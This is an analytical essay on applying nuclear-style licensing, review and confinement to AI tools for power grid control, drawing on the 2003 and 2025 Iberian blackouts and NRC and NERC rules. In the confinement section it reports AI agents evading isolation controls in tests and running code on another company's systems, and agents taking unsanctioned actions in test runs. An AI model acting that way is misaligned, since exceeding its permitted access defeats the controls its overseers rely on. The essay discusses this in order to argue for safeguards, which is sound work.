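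AI research covers most of these rows. *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) discusses forecasts, estimates of conditions where the grid has few sensors, and suggested responses to alarms. It calls human oversight crucial, but an operator has far more time to check a day-ahead forecast than an alarm assistant's suggestion during a storm. Cassiadoro and colleagues list a project to use deep reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, for real-time emergency control. If a human had to approve each action there, either the tool would act too late or the approval would be a formality.

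Most of the AI that grid companies describe publicly is in the last row, where lack of time is a weak reason for skipping a second check. A planner who receives a forecast at noon for the following evening has time to compare it with another model's forecast and ask a colleague about it.

### Two blackouts with very different timelines

In 2003, FirstEnergy lost its first important line at 15:05, and the line whose loss started the uncontrollable cascade failed at 16:05:57. Operators therefore had about an hour to act. The cascade was mostly over by about 16:13.

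Ordinary software could have warned them early in that hour. NERC found that a program that tests the effects of possible failures would have alerted FirstEnergy after the first line failed, if the company had run it automatically every 5 to 15 minutes. One of MISO's tools would have identified a possible overload by 15:10 if it had had current data on line outages. PJM, the neighbouring reliability coordinator, knew as early as 15:48 of a possible overload on the line that started the cascade, but PJM and MISO had no effective procedure for handling such a warning. A second person would have had plenty of time to review FirstEnergy's decisions, but there were none to review because nobody there knew that a decision was necessary.

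The Iberian collapse was far quicker. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, the power swings had stopped by 12:22, and the voltage was below 420 kilovolts, the usual European upper limit, ten minutes later. From 12:32:00 it began to rise at many places. The rest took less than a minute and a half:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, removing 355 megawatts of generation |
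| 12:33:16 | 727 megawatts disconnect near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 megawatts start to disconnect across several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France, a direct-current line, disconnects |

Even the rules for classifying incidents are suited to slower events, since they count high voltage as a violation only if it lasts more than 30 seconds. According to a passage from ENTSO-E's final report, reproduced in *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026), voltage in Spain was more than 10 per cent above normal for only 16 seconds. This high voltage helped destabilise the grid but was too brief to count as a violation.

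Power Magazine reports that the failures unfolded faster than human operators could respond. When the voltage started to rise, only about 58 per cent of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected, according to ENTSO-E, and staff had no time to switch on the rest by hand.

Adding heavy rotating generators to the grid would not have given the operators enough time either. Such generators slow a fall in frequency, but Power Magazine reports that Spain and Portugal still lost synchronization with the rest of the European grid when ENTSO-E's expert panel simulated having more of them. The panel recommended automatic control of shunt reactors instead.

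Operators did have time the night before. EPRI, an industry research institute, notes that one generator became unavailable that night and nobody replaced it. The next day, fewer of the scheduled plants were controlling voltage than on any other day recorded in 2025. A second planner could have spent an hour reviewing whether to replace the generator without delaying anything. A nuclear-style check on AI advice about voltage would therefore work better in day-ahead scheduling than at the control desk at 12:32.

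### A time budget for one recommendation

Suppose an important line goes over a critical limit, and an AI tool recommends raising output at one power plant and lowering it at another. The table gives invented but plausible times for each step, in minutes. EPRI says the programs that look for such problems typically run every 5 or 10 minutes, or when an event triggers them, so the first step assumes the longest wait in a five-minute cycle.

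| Step | One operator | With a second check |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the next run of the analysis program | 5 | 5 |
| Tool prepares its recommendation | 1 | 1 |
| Operator tests the recommendation in a simulation | 5 | 5 |
| Second person repeats the test | – | 5 |
| Operator instructs the plants, and they repeat it back | 2 | 2 |
| Plants change their output | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 19 | 24 |

Both versions meet a 30-minute limit, though the second check uses up almost half of the margin. Neither meets a 15-minute limit. If the operator could solve the problem by switching equipment remotely, the last two steps would take almost no time. One operator could then finish in about 11 minutes, within the 15-minute limit, while two would need about 16 and miss it.

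In 2003, PJM had noticed the possible overload 18 minutes before the line failed, so the wait for the analysis program was over. By the same figures, one operator would have needed 14 minutes from then, and two operators would have needed 19. In Spain, the tool's one minute would have taken up all the time between the start of the voltage rise and the loss of the Granada transformer.

A real emergency usually produces several problems at once. If *n* recommendations arrive together and the operator takes them in turn, the last action is complete after

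14 + 5*n* minutes with one operator, or 19 + 5*n* with a second check.

Here the second person checks one recommendation while the operator studies the next. Within a 30-minute limit, one operator can deal with three recommendations, or two if each needs a second check. Checking every recommendation twice is hardest during a storm, when a wrong one is most dangerous. Cassiadoro and colleagues also describe how operators' tasks in a major event have different deadlines and depend on one another, so staff need time to decide what to do first.

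A control room can save some of this time. If a second person is free, two people can test a recommendation at the same time, which brings its total back to 19 minutes. Companies can also run the analysis program whenever a line fails instead of waiting for the next cycle. Better still, they can have the tool prepare responses to likely failures during quiet periods, when two people can study them. The operator can then choose among the approved responses later.

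### What experiments show about human review

The budget assumes an operator can judge a recommendation in five minutes, but an experiment at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, suggests it can take longer. In *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022) tested ACAT, an early AI tool, in a replica control room. ACAT uses a neural network to recommend ways to keep the grid within its limits if a piece of equipment fails. The study had one pilot participant, who had control-room expertise, so it mainly tested the method.

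The participant spent three part-days on a simulated network and worked through seven scenarios (three easy, three medium and one hard), doing each one with and without ACAT's advice on different days. The participant could always consult an operations manual and was free to ignore the tool. The researchers recorded the time taken, the actions, any remaining violations, and heart rhythm as a sign of mental effort. After each trial, they also asked about workload and trust.

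In one easy scenario, the participant remembered the answer, so the time with ACAT is meaningless. In the other six, the first attempt without ACAT took an average of 7.8 minutes, compared with 9.1 minutes with it, assuming the published times are in seconds, as they appear to be. The participant worked more slowly with ACAT in four of the six scenarios, but in three of those four, the participant used ACAT first and had already seen the problem when working without it. ACAT had no statistically significant effect on time.

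The slowest trial is more troubling, because familiarity can't explain it. The participant had already solved the scenario, which involved the loss of a transformer, in under eight minutes without help, but took more than 15 with ACAT, partly because they checked the recommendation further. The solution with ACAT was better by the researchers' measure, since it required smaller changes to the grid. But in a real control room it could come too late, because the experiment's manual gave operators 15 minutes to deal with the most serious low-voltage problems.

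The participant said that interpreting ACAT's advice took longer than solving the problem without it. One easily fixed reason was that ACAT identified places by number, while operators know substations by name. A more serious fault was that ACAT too often recommended cutting off customers. The participant solved every scenario without cutting anyone off, and in most of them trusted the written procedures more than the tool.

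If both people in the earlier time budget took the nine minutes that the participant averaged with ACAT, the total would rise from 24 minutes to 32 and exceed the 30-minute limit. That is probably too pessimistic, since the participant was new to the simulated network and the recorded times include carrying out the solution. But a company that wants a second check should measure how long its own staff need before it writes the check into a procedure.

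In one trial, the participant found a solution that removed every violation in the practice system, but left out one step when applying it to the simulated live grid, confident that fewer actions would be enough. Some violations remained. A colleague comparing the live actions with the tested plan could have spotted the missing step in seconds, without repeating the analysis. Software could make the same comparison.

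The PNNL participant distrusted an immature tool, so the experiment provides little evidence about the opposite danger, automation bias, in which people rely too much on a tool that is nearly always right. A 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues tested this more directly, although it used students in a simulated flight task, not control-room staff. Participants with a highly reliable computer aid missed events that it failed to flag, and sometimes followed its wrong advice even though accurate instruments contradicted it. Participants without the aid did better at monitoring. *Human Factors Considerations in Artificial Intelligence Applications for Nuclear Power Plants*, a review from Idaho National Laboratory, covers trust and explainability and identifies remaining research gaps.

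Automation bias also affects how much a second reviewer helps. Suppose the first operator misses 10 per cent of the tool's errors. A second person who is equally good and works independently would reduce that to 1 per cent. If the second person sees that a colleague has already approved the advice and therefore misses half of the remaining errors, the figure is 5 per cent. The check takes five minutes either way. To get the full benefit, the second person should form a view before seeing the first person's answer. Experiments should include wrong recommendations to measure how often the pair catches them.

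### Approving an automatic response in advance

When there is no time to review an action, engineers can review the rule that produces it in advance. Regulators examine the design of a reactor protection system long before any accident, and the system can then shut down the reactor without an operator's approval. For the fastest grid events, the relevant nuclear precedent is therefore equipment review, and operator licensing is of little use.

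The grid already uses automatic systems called remedial action schemes, which watch for a particular condition, such as the loss of two lines, and respond with a preset action, such as disconnecting a power plant. NERC's rules require the reliability coordinator to review a new scheme before it goes into service, and planners must evaluate it again at least every five years. Engineers can therefore spend weeks checking a response that the equipment will later carry out in a fraction of a second.

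This can replace live review only for the conditions the engineers considered. Power Magazine reports that the automatic systems that cut off customers in Iberia worked as designed, but their designers had mainly prepared for falling frequency, not a rapid rise in voltage.

A trained model makes the problem harder, because engineers can't list every condition in which it will act. They can still limit the damage, for example by letting an AI controller switch shunt reactors but not disconnect customers, capping how much it can change in a minute, and having it hand over to a simple fixed rule when measurements leave the range they tested. Nuclear designers also have to plan for a single fault that disables several safeguards. CustomsMobile's copy of the NRC's design criteria tells them to consider "systematic, nonrandom, concurrent failures" of backup elements in protection systems. So an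 AI controller and its backup should not rely on the same model or the same voltage reading.

Operators would still make the slower decisions. They could decide before a storm whether to turn the automatic scheme on, and turn it off when the network no longer resembles the one the engineers studied. NERC's rules already support this by requiring transmission operators to monitor the status of remedial action schemes and to account for the schemes' known faults and limitations in the half-hourly assessment. If NERC classed fast AI controllers as remedial action schemes, operators would have to check every 30 minutes whether each one was still working within its limits. They would have time to do that, but not to approve each action.

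## Whether a licence designed for people can cover a learning system

Engineers can approve an automatic response in advance only if they can predict what it will do. The NRC predicts how human operators will behave by examining them. A trained model could take a similar examination and might well score higher than most candidates. But its score would be a weaker guide to its behaviour, because the examination relies on facts about people that may not hold for models.

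### Why a short examination works for people

A reactor operator's simulator test covers a few of the hundreds of events that could occur at the plant. Examiners accept such a small sample because a person who does well on one task usually does well on related ones. A candidate who can find a leak in one cooling loop has learned physics that applies to the other loops. Candidates also bring common sense that nobody tests. They know that a gauge showing no flow at full power is probably broken, and when a situation makes no sense, they tend to slow down or call a colleague.

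Examiners also assume that candidates will stay much the same. Skills usually fade over months, so a two-year requalification cycle can catch the decline. Licensed operators have their careers at stake, so they have reason to admit doubt before they act.

A machine-learning model may do well on the examined tasks and badly on related ones, because it learns whatever patterns predict the right answer in its training data, including accidental ones. Suppose that, in five years of records, low voltage at one substation nearly always accompanied an overload on a nearby line. The model may learn to treat the low voltage as a sign of the overload. If the company then rebuilds the substation and the voltage no longer drops, the model may miss the next overload. A human operator could have learned the same rule of thumb, but would probably know about the rebuilding.

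Large language models weaken this objection, because their training covers a great deal of power engineering, including what happens when a company rebuilds a substation. But they can also make up plausible answers. In *AI and Operational Boundaries*, a paper on AI in nuclear control rooms from Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, Bye (2026) points out that engineers can, to some extent, check that a conventional machine-learning model returns the same output for the same input. They can then treat that model much like other software. So a grid company may have to choose between a narrow model that behaves repeatably but covers nothing outside its data, and a broad one that covers far more but is harder to predict.

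In the opinion column *AI Has to be Reliable Before We Trust it with our Grid*, Knuckey (2026) puts repeatability first among four requirements for grid AI. The others are structured knowledge, traceable reasoning and the ability to answer "I don't know". Repeatability makes test results reproducible, but a model can also give the same wrong answer every time. The ability to say "I don't know" is closer to what examiners rely on in people, but it also needs testing because a model may be most confident where its data are poorest.

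Models can also change faster than people, since a supplier can replace one overnight with a version that has the same name but behaves differently. World Nuclear News' *Guidelines drawn up for AI use in nuclear sector* reports that a joint 2024 paper by the American, British and Canadian nuclear regulators treated retraining as a possible benefit, because a model could learn quickly from new experience. MeriTalk reports that the paper also called the rapid pace of AI "somewhat antithetical" to the industry's slow way of making changes. A company can avoid the problem by freezing its model, but the model then becomes outdated as new solar farms and data centres alter the grid.

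When the NRC revokes an operator's licence, it removes one careless person and warns the rest. A regulator that banned a faulty model could remove every copy of it on the same day, which is more than it can achieve by revoking one person's licence. But the threat of a ban would not deter the model, which has no career to lose, so any deterrent has to work on the supplier and the grid company.

Examiners could give a model thousands of test cases, and a result for one copy would apply to every identical copy. An examination for a model should therefore be much longer than one for a person.

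### How many trials are enough

Suppose a model fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent and drawn at random from the conditions it will meet in service. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who want 95 per cent confidence look for the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

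because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. To show that a model fails less than once in 1,000 uses, testers need about 3,000 trials without a failure. If they see one failure, they need about 4,700 trials in total.

Bye writes that nuclear process control requires failure rates of around one in a million, whereas an AI engineer elsewhere might be satisfied with 94 per cent accuracy. By the same formula, showing a rate of one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure.

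The formula also shows how much an operator's examination relies on background knowledge about people. If examiners treated three successful simulator scenarios as random trials and knew nothing else, the candidate's failure rate could still be as high as 63 per cent. Nobody thinks a licensed operator's failure rate could be that high, because the training, the written exam and ordinary experience of people are also evidence. Testers have much less evidence of this kind about a new model.

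Even 3,000 trials can miss a serious weakness. A condition present in 0.1 per cent of cases would appear in only about three trials, with a 5 per cent chance of not appearing at all. If the model handled all three correctly, its failure rate in that condition could still be as high as 63 per cent.

Suppose the condition is an ice storm while a major line is out for repair, and the model gives bad advice in half of these cases. That produces an overall failure rate of 0.05 per cent, half of a 0.1 per cent limit. If the model makes no other mistakes, it has about a 22 per cent chance of passing all 3,000 trials. The company could then truthfully report that its tool met the standard, and its operators would discover the weakness only when those conditions occurred on the grid.

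Live use is a slow way to collect trials. A control room that consults a tool ten times a day needs 300 days to reach 3,000 cases, and cases from the same afternoon are hardly independent. If the supplier updates the model every month, each version gets only about 300 cases, enough to show a failure rate below 1 per cent. Testers can carry over some confidence if the new version gives the same answers as the old one on a large set of past cases, but the answers that the supplier meant to change have no track record.

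### Testing the rare cases on purpose

Testers can choose the conditions in a simulator. To show that a model fails in less than 1 per cent of ice storms, they need to run about 300 simulated ice storms without a failure. If ice storms make up 0.1 per cent of cases, random sampling would take about 300,000 trials to include that many.

Testers can then combine the results. If condition *i* accounts for a share wᵢ of all cases, and the model fails in that condition with probability pᵢ, its overall failure rate is

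Σ wᵢ pᵢ

A regulator could limit each pᵢ as well as the total, so that good results in mild weather would no longer make up for bad ones in icy weather.

Simulator tests cover only the conditions that testers think of beforehand. The 2025 Iberian blackout was the first of its kind, so test cases based on earlier blackouts might have included nothing like it. The simulator also has to reproduce the data the model would receive during the real event. A simulated ice storm might bring down the right lines but leave every meter working, while a real one also cuts communications and leaves old readings on the screen. A model that passed 300 trials of the simulated storm could still fail in a real one.

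Testers also need cases that the developer did not use for training. Nuclear Engineering International describes the usual precaution of setting some data aside and checking that the model's errors on it are similar to its errors on the training data. This is easy for ordinary days, but if a company's records contain four ice storms, setting two aside for testing leaves only two for training.

Researchers have tested learning agents on simulated grids, notably in Learning to Run a Power Network, a series of competitions started by the French transmission operator RTE. An agent can switch equipment or change generation every five simulated minutes, and a scenario ends early if the grid collapses. In the 2020 competition, an agent that did nothing scored 0 and the maximum was 100. The winning team, from Baidu, scored about 59 in a test where an opponent kept disconnecting lines and about 26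 in a test on a larger network with varying amounts of renewable generation. The tests differed in too many ways to compare directly, but a utility could not have used the first score to predict the second.

Agents have improved since then, and their failures are probably more useful to a regulator than their scores. In 2024 Malte Lehna and colleagues gathered about 40,000 data points from scenarios that three agents had failed on the competition's 2022 network. The failures fell into five groups, so testers could aim further trials at each. The researchers also trained a model to predict failures, and in 87 per cent of cases it correctly predicted whether the grid would survive. Its warnings could help operators, but it would be wrong about one time in eight. The simulations also leave out much of a control room's work, such as keeping a line dead while a crew repairs it.

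Commercial demonstrations are weaker evidence. In one that Knuckey describes, an operator told an AI system connected to a digital substation to open a disconnector, and the system rejected the command because a circuit breaker had to open first. No software engineer had coded this rule; the system had taken it from the utility's written procedure. Rejecting the command was correct, but this was a single trial, and conventional interlocks have prevented the same mistake in substations for decades.

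### How nuclear rules treat software

The NRC reviews the software in a reactor's safety systems as part of the plant's design, and does not treat an operator's licence as proof that the plant's software works. It wants evidence of how developers built the software as well as how it performs. Developers write down each requirement, trace it to the code, and have people outside the design team check both. They also try to keep safety software simple so that its behaviour and response time are predictable.

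A trained model fits this process badly. Its developers can write a requirement, such as "never recommend a plan that overloads a line", but no particular piece of code carries it out. The model's behaviour depends on thousands to billions of numerical weights set in training. Reviewers can examine the training data, the training program and the test results, but they can't trace the requirement through the model as they would through a conventional program.

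Even for conventional software, the NRC wants protection against faults that testing missed. A reactor protection system may have four channels that can each signal for a shutdown, but if all four run the same program, they share its bugs. Since 1993, NRC policy has required applicants to analyse such common-mode failures and, if one could defeat a safety function, to provide a different means of performing it. The control room must also have displays and manual controls that work independently of the computers. In 2023 the NRC began to let applicants use risk analysis to justify other solutions.

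After a plant enters service, Section 50.59 of the NRC's regulations governs changes to it. A company may alter the plant without asking the NRC first if the change leaves the technical specifications alone and passes eight tests. Among other things, the company must consider whether the change could:

- more than minimally increase the likelihood of a malfunction in equipment important to safety
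- create the possibility of a new type of accident
- cause a malfunction whose result the plant's safety analysis has not evaluated.

If the change fails any of the eight tests, the company needs a licence amendment from the NRC. Otherwise it keeps a written evaluation and sends the agency a summary at least every two years. The NRC may still revise these details. Its July 2026 proposal, which is 553 pages long according to Patel (2026) in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, covers the part of the regulations that contains Section 50.59.

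If a grid company applied these tests to a retrained model, the one about unevaluated malfunctions would probably be the hardest to pass. An engineer can usually list the ways a new pump might fail, but nobody may know how a new version of a model might fail until they test it. The company would still have to justify in writing why the change was acceptable, and if the supplier retrained the model monthly, it would have to repeat the analysis each time. The company would probably have the model retrained less often or keep it away from the most important functions, either of which would make the tool safer but less useful.

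### What nuclear regulators have decided about AI

By late 2026, nuclear regulators had general principles for AI but no settled method for approving a learning model. The NRC considers how each AI tool will be used within activities it already regulates, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions About AI*, last updated in January 2026. It does not regulate AI as a separate technology. In October 2024, it published a review of its regulations and more than 500 guides, which found them "generally sufficient", with some areas in need of clarification. It repeated that conclusion in November 2026.

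The Southwest Research Institute, which did the analysis for the NRC, found potential gaps in 71 guides. Many of these guides assume that a person will carry out tasks such as periodic tests. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the guides on safety software were adequate for AI but might need additions. The institute also wanted fail-safe designs that detect strange outputs and inputs very different from the training data, and that stop errors from spreading.

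NRC staff are still working out how to judge an application. At a September 2025 workshop, a working group reported that, without guidance, both applicants and reviewers found it hard to tell whether an application was complete. NRC staff also asked whether the industry would prefer to write the guidance itself. At the same workshop, Vilim, Munson and Dennis (2025), in *What Would Review of an AI Application Look Like?*, described a mock application they had prepared to practise the review. It was for a machine-learning safety tool that monitored the condition of equipment. Their report on it was still a draft in March 2026, according to NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops*.

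In May 2026 NRC staff presented a graded approach to condition monitoring. Scrutiny would depend on the equipment's importance to safety, the monitoring tool's function, the consequences of a failure and the maturity of the method. The staff were still developing a framework for condition monitoring that uses machine learning.

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) is at a similar stage. A March route map (ONR, 2026) suggests the core elements of a framework and sets out the research still to do. In May ONR published the results of a seven-month project in which regulators and companies explored how to assure AI for computer vision and data classification. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* states that these results are not a formal regulatory position.

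International bodies have not settled the matter either. The IAEA's *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry* (September 2025) offers advice without claiming a consensus of member states. The American Nuclear Society's *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* reports that the project's participants still found it difficult to justify AI on technical grounds, and concluded that an AI system's ability to explain itself is not enough for uses with higher safety consequences.

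Some critics consider this negligent. The Fierce Network opinion piece *Unregulated nuclear AI is here* complains that four American reactors already use AI although the NRC has no rules specifically for it. "Unregulated" is too strong, because the NRC's existing requirements apply to safety equipment whatever software it contains. Bye argues that safety requirements should not change with the technology. The unsolved problem is how an applicant can show that a learning model meets them.

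A grid regulator could adopt the nuclear industry's methods for conventional software, which have been used for decades. But nuclear regulators are still writing a procedure for approving learning models, so there is no proven one to adopt.

### Whether a model update would trigger a review

The grid's nearest equivalent to Section 50.59 is CIP-010, the NERC cyber-security standard that covers changes to control systems. NERC's *CIP-010-4*, the version being replaced in late 2026, requires companies to list the software on their high- and medium-impact systems, including the version of each commercial or open-source application. They must authorise and document any departure from the list. If a supplier issued a new release of an AI application, someone at the company would have to approve it and then verify that it had not weakened the required security controls. The standard doesn't require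 anyone to check whether the new release gives better or worse advice.

NERC's *CIP-010-5*, the new version, drops the compulsory list. A company has to authorise only those changes that alter the behaviour of a technical security control, such as a firewall rule or a password policy, and the company defines which changes do so. The standard gives software updates as an example of a change that may qualify.

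NERC's *Technical Rationale and Justification for Reliability Standard CIP-010-5* (2024) explains that the standard is meant to cover a change to how an antivirus program updates itself, but not the regular lists of new threats that the program downloads. A new set of model weights is rather like one of those lists, since it gives a program new data and leaves its security settings alone. A company could reasonably conclude that new weights need no authorisation.

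The table shows the likely result for four kinds of change. NERC did not write either standard with AI models in mind, so auditors could disagree about some of these results.

| Change | CIP-010-4 | CIP-010-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier installs a new release of the application | Company authorises it and checks security | Company authorises it only if it alters a security control |
| Supplier sends new model weights for the same release | Depends on whether the company lists the weights as software | Probably no authorisation |
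| Tool retrains itself on the company's data | Depends on how the company defines its list | Probably no authorisation |
| Supplier updates a model on a system outside the standard's scope | No requirement | No requirement |

Both versions also require companies, where possible, to verify who supplied new software and that nobody has tampered with it. Under FERC's order, CIP-010-5 becomes mandatory in July 2028, but companies could adopt it as early as late November 2026.

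In *AI Change Management for Utilities*, a September 2026 article from the security consultancy Ampyx Cyber, Keirsten Brager warns utilities about this gap. She notes that a model update, a new feature in a product the company approved two years earlier, or an employee connecting an approved tool to a new source of data can alter the recommendation on an operator's screen without going through the company's change process. A consultancy has an interest in finding gaps, but the wording of both standards supports Brager's point.

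CIP-010 and Section 50.59 both let the company make the first decision about a change, but only Section 50.59 requires it to consider whether the change could make equipment fail more often or in a new way. Under CIP-010, the company can approve an update that doubles the model's error rate, provided the security controls still work.

### Confining a model that nobody has approved

Proving that a model is safe may be harder than making its failures harmless. Bye discusses a machine-learning agent used in the chemical industry to control the level of a tank, which a standard controller could not do. To use something similar in a nuclear plant, engineers would first restrict its inputs and outputs so they could test it for that single purpose. They would also keep a conventional safety system to handle the consequences of a failure. The plant's safety case would then rest on the conventional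 system, and the AI would not need to meet the same standard.

A grid company could do the same by letting an unapproved model propose changes in power plant output and having a fixed program reject any proposal that breaks the N-1 rule. This could greatly reduce the testing. It takes about 300 clean trials to show that the model gives bad advice in less than 1 per cent of cases, and about 30 to show that the fixed program misses less than 10 per cent of bad proposals. If both are true, a bad action would get through less than 0.1 per cent of the time. Testing the model alone to that standard would take 3,000 trials and give only slightly more confidence.

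The saving is real only if the 30 bad proposals resemble the model's real mistakes. After 300 clean trials, testers have no examples of those mistakes, so they must invent some, and a checking program that catches invented errors may miss real ones. Each update brings back this problem, because a new version may make new kinds of mistake. Still, the checking program stays the same, and it is small enough for engineers to review by conventional methods.

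A checking program can block a model's bad actions, but it has nothing to reject if the model fails to recommend cutting off customers in time or hides an important alarm. It may also approve a series of steps that are each harmless but dangerous together, like the switching that calmed Spain's power swings in 2025 but raised the voltage.

Bye asks, "Can there be human oversight without human insight?" Human approval is a weaker barrier than it seems, because people may approve actions they don't understand.

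The model itself must also be unable to get around its confinement, which is a bigger concern with capable AI agents than with a neural network that outputs one number. Brager recounts an August 2026 report from OpenAI about models that got around isolation controls during internal cyber-security tests and ran code on the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The UK AI Security Institute reported unsanctioned actions by agents in 10 of its 122 cyber-security test runs. Those tests involved hacking, so they don't show how often a grid assistant would misbehave. But they are a good reason to give an agent no connection to the equipment, instead of connecting it and instructing it to stay within limits.

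Companies can also undo confinement by accident. Bye warns of hidden links between systems that designers meant to keep separate. A tool that searches old incident reports for engineers needs little regulation. If the company later connects that tool to the control room to advise operators during an emergency, it needs much stricter checks.

Confinement works best where a model proposes an action that a simple program can test beforehand, such as changing a plant's output or opening a line. A regulator could then approve the limits and the checking program, and let the company update the model with fewer formal reviews. Confinement helps much less with forecasts, which a program can't test in the same way. With an alarm filter, the company can at least send a fixed list of critical alarms straight to the operators' screens, so no update to the model can hide them.

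## What nuclear rigour costs and whether it slows useful technology

A grid company that can confine a model avoids some formal reviews, which matters because nuclear-style reviews are slow and expensive. They require a company to pay for training and examining people and for approving software and its later versions. The company also loses the benefits of a tool while it waits for approval. This loss does not appear in its accounts, but it can be as large as the expense of either training or approval.

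### Training and examining people

Licensing a reactor operator takes 18 to 24 months, according to the National Center for Energy Analytics' *The Nuclear Workforce*. The Department of Energy gives the median salary for the job as $122,610. At that salary, a company would pay a trainee between $184,000 and $245,000 before the trainee could work the controls alone. Trainees usually earn less, but the estimate leaves out the cost of instructors, examinations and the simulator. A full simulator generally costs more than $10 million, because it has to copy one plant's control room.

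About 3,600 people hold active licences for US power reactors, according to the NRC's *Operator Licensing*, or roughly 38 for each of the 94 reactors the NRC lists. Many plants rotate their crews so that each spends about one week in six in training. At the median salary, that training time costs the industry around $74 million a year in pay, or a little under $800,000 per reactor. A reactor earns that in about 13 hours, based on the revenue figures Davis and Wolfram used, so its owner can easily afford the training.

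The same programme would cost more for the grid. NERC certifies several thousand system operators. If there are 6,000, and they earn as much as reactor operators, training them all for 18 to 24 months would cost between $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion in pay. A one-week course on an AI tool, ending in a simulator test, would cost about $14 million. Most large grid companies already own simulators, though someone would have to connect the tool to them.

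A licence can also create a shortage of staff. *The Nuclear Workforce* forecasts that the number of nuclear operators and technicians will grow more slowly than other groups of workers because licensing takes so long. Staffing one grid desk around the clock takes five or six people. If only licensed people could use a tool, a company that lost two of them might have to switch the tool off on some shifts until it had trained replacements. A licence tied to one company's network would make this worse, since the company couldn't simply hire a qualified operator from a neighbour.

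### Approving software

The Limerick plant in Pennsylvania is the best recent guide to how long software approval takes. Its owner, Constellation, wants to replace several analogue safety systems with a single digital one. NRC's *Limerick Generating Station, Units 1 and 2* (2026) dates the application to September 26, 2022, and the approval to January 2, 2026. The NRC accepted the application for review on December 9, 2022. The whole process took just over 39 months, and the approval letter lists 30 supplements from the company.

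Constellation caused some of that paperwork itself. In September 2023 it replaced the entire application because it had put confidential information in the public parts. The content barely changed, so the mistake may not have added much to the review. The NRC approved the design without waiting for every test, on condition that Constellation finish the seismic, environmental and electromagnetic testing of critical hardware before restarting each reactor with the new system.

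Constellation (2026) puts the project's cost at $167 million for the two reactors. Most of that pays for new control rooms and equipment, which would have been necessary even without a regulator. The NRC has recently charged a little over $300 an hour for its reviews, so even 20,000 hours would have cost about $6 million, less than 4 per cent of the total. Constellation's engineers also had to prepare the application and answer questions, which may have cost more than the fees.

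Plant licensees pay the NRC an annual fee of roughly $5 million for each operating reactor, in addition to hourly charges. The NRC has been preparing fixed caps on its service fees, which would make the price of a review more predictable but would not reduce the applicant's work.

A grid AI tool would be much cheaper to install than a reactor protection system, so approval would make up a larger share of the total cost. The tool would also change more often. If its supplier released a new version every month, the approved version would be 39 releases out of date by the end of a review as long as Limerick's. Limerick is an extreme comparison, because it was the first project of its kind and involved systems that shut down a reactor. Nuclear plants can also make many smaller changes without asking the NRC first. But a grid regulator that required full approval for every update would effectively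 forbid frequent updates.

### Why reactors still use analogue equipment

Much of the American reactor fleet still relies on analogue controls, as NRC (2026) acknowledged when it announced the Limerick decision. Critics of nuclear-style oversight can cite this as a warning for the grid. Digital equipment can test itself and help staff find faults, yet regulation seems to have kept it out of the systems where it could be most useful.

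Idaho National Laboratory's *Safety Related Instrumentation Control Pilot Upgrade* (2024) supports part of this argument. It says regulatory barriers "largely precluded" modernisation of the most important safety controls, but that the industry and the NRC have since removed most of those barriers. The laboratory works on the government programme that supported the Limerick upgrade, so it is well informed but not neutral. The revised guidance that the paper credits for this change dates from 2018, and Limerick's approval still took more than three years.

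Regulation can't be the whole explanation, because the NRC had approved digital safety equipment before. Duke Energy began installing digital protection systems at its Oconee plant in South Carolina in 2011. The NRC also notes that companies have used the flexibility in its existing rules to make targeted digital upgrades. Companies could have pursued at least smaller projects, but many did not do so for their safety systems.

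Plant owners had commercial reasons to delay upgrades. The old equipment works, and staff know how to maintain it. Constellation plans to install Limerick's new control rooms in phases, during refuelling shutdowns. A ten-day overrun at one reactor would lose about $14 million in revenue at the rate Davis and Wolfram used. An owner who expected to close the plant in a few years might never recover the cost of the upgrade, even with instant approval.

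These reasons are hard to separate from regulation. A company may decide that an upgrade isn't worth the money partly because it expects a long review, then record that as a business decision. A fair test would compare safety systems with digital equipment that plants can install without the NRC's prior approval. If companies upgraded that equipment promptly but left safety systems alone, regulation would deserve most of the blame. Without that comparison, the evidence supports a narrower conclusion, that regulation has been a major obstacle to replacing safety systems but is a weaker explanation for old equipment elsewhere in the plant.

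Grid companies face less of this problem because they can usually run a new tool alongside the old one without shutting anything down. Approval would therefore account for more of any delay. The nuclear experience may overstate how slowly companies adopt technology in general, but understate how much a slow regulator would matter on the grid.

### What AI has done for grids so far

Delaying an AI tool is expensive only if the tool works, and most published claims about grid AI are projections or measurements of something other than money. The best evidence is for forecasting. In 2019 Britain's grid operator reported that a machine-learning model developed with the Alan Turing Institute had made its solar forecasts about a third more accurate. This should let the operator keep fewer power plants in reserve, but the accuracy figure doesn't measure that reduction.

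In the same year, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind reported that using AI to forecast wind power 36 hours ahead had made the power roughly 20 per cent more valuable than if it were sold without any commitment to deliver at a set time. A conventional forecast would also have allowed some commitments, so only part of the gain came from the AI. The gain went to the owner of the wind power.

The evidence that AI advice helps in control rooms is much weaker. ACAT, the tool tested in the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory pilot, saved no time for the pilot's one participant. CAISO's first measure for its outage assistant was staff time saved, which is worth much less than an avoided blackout.

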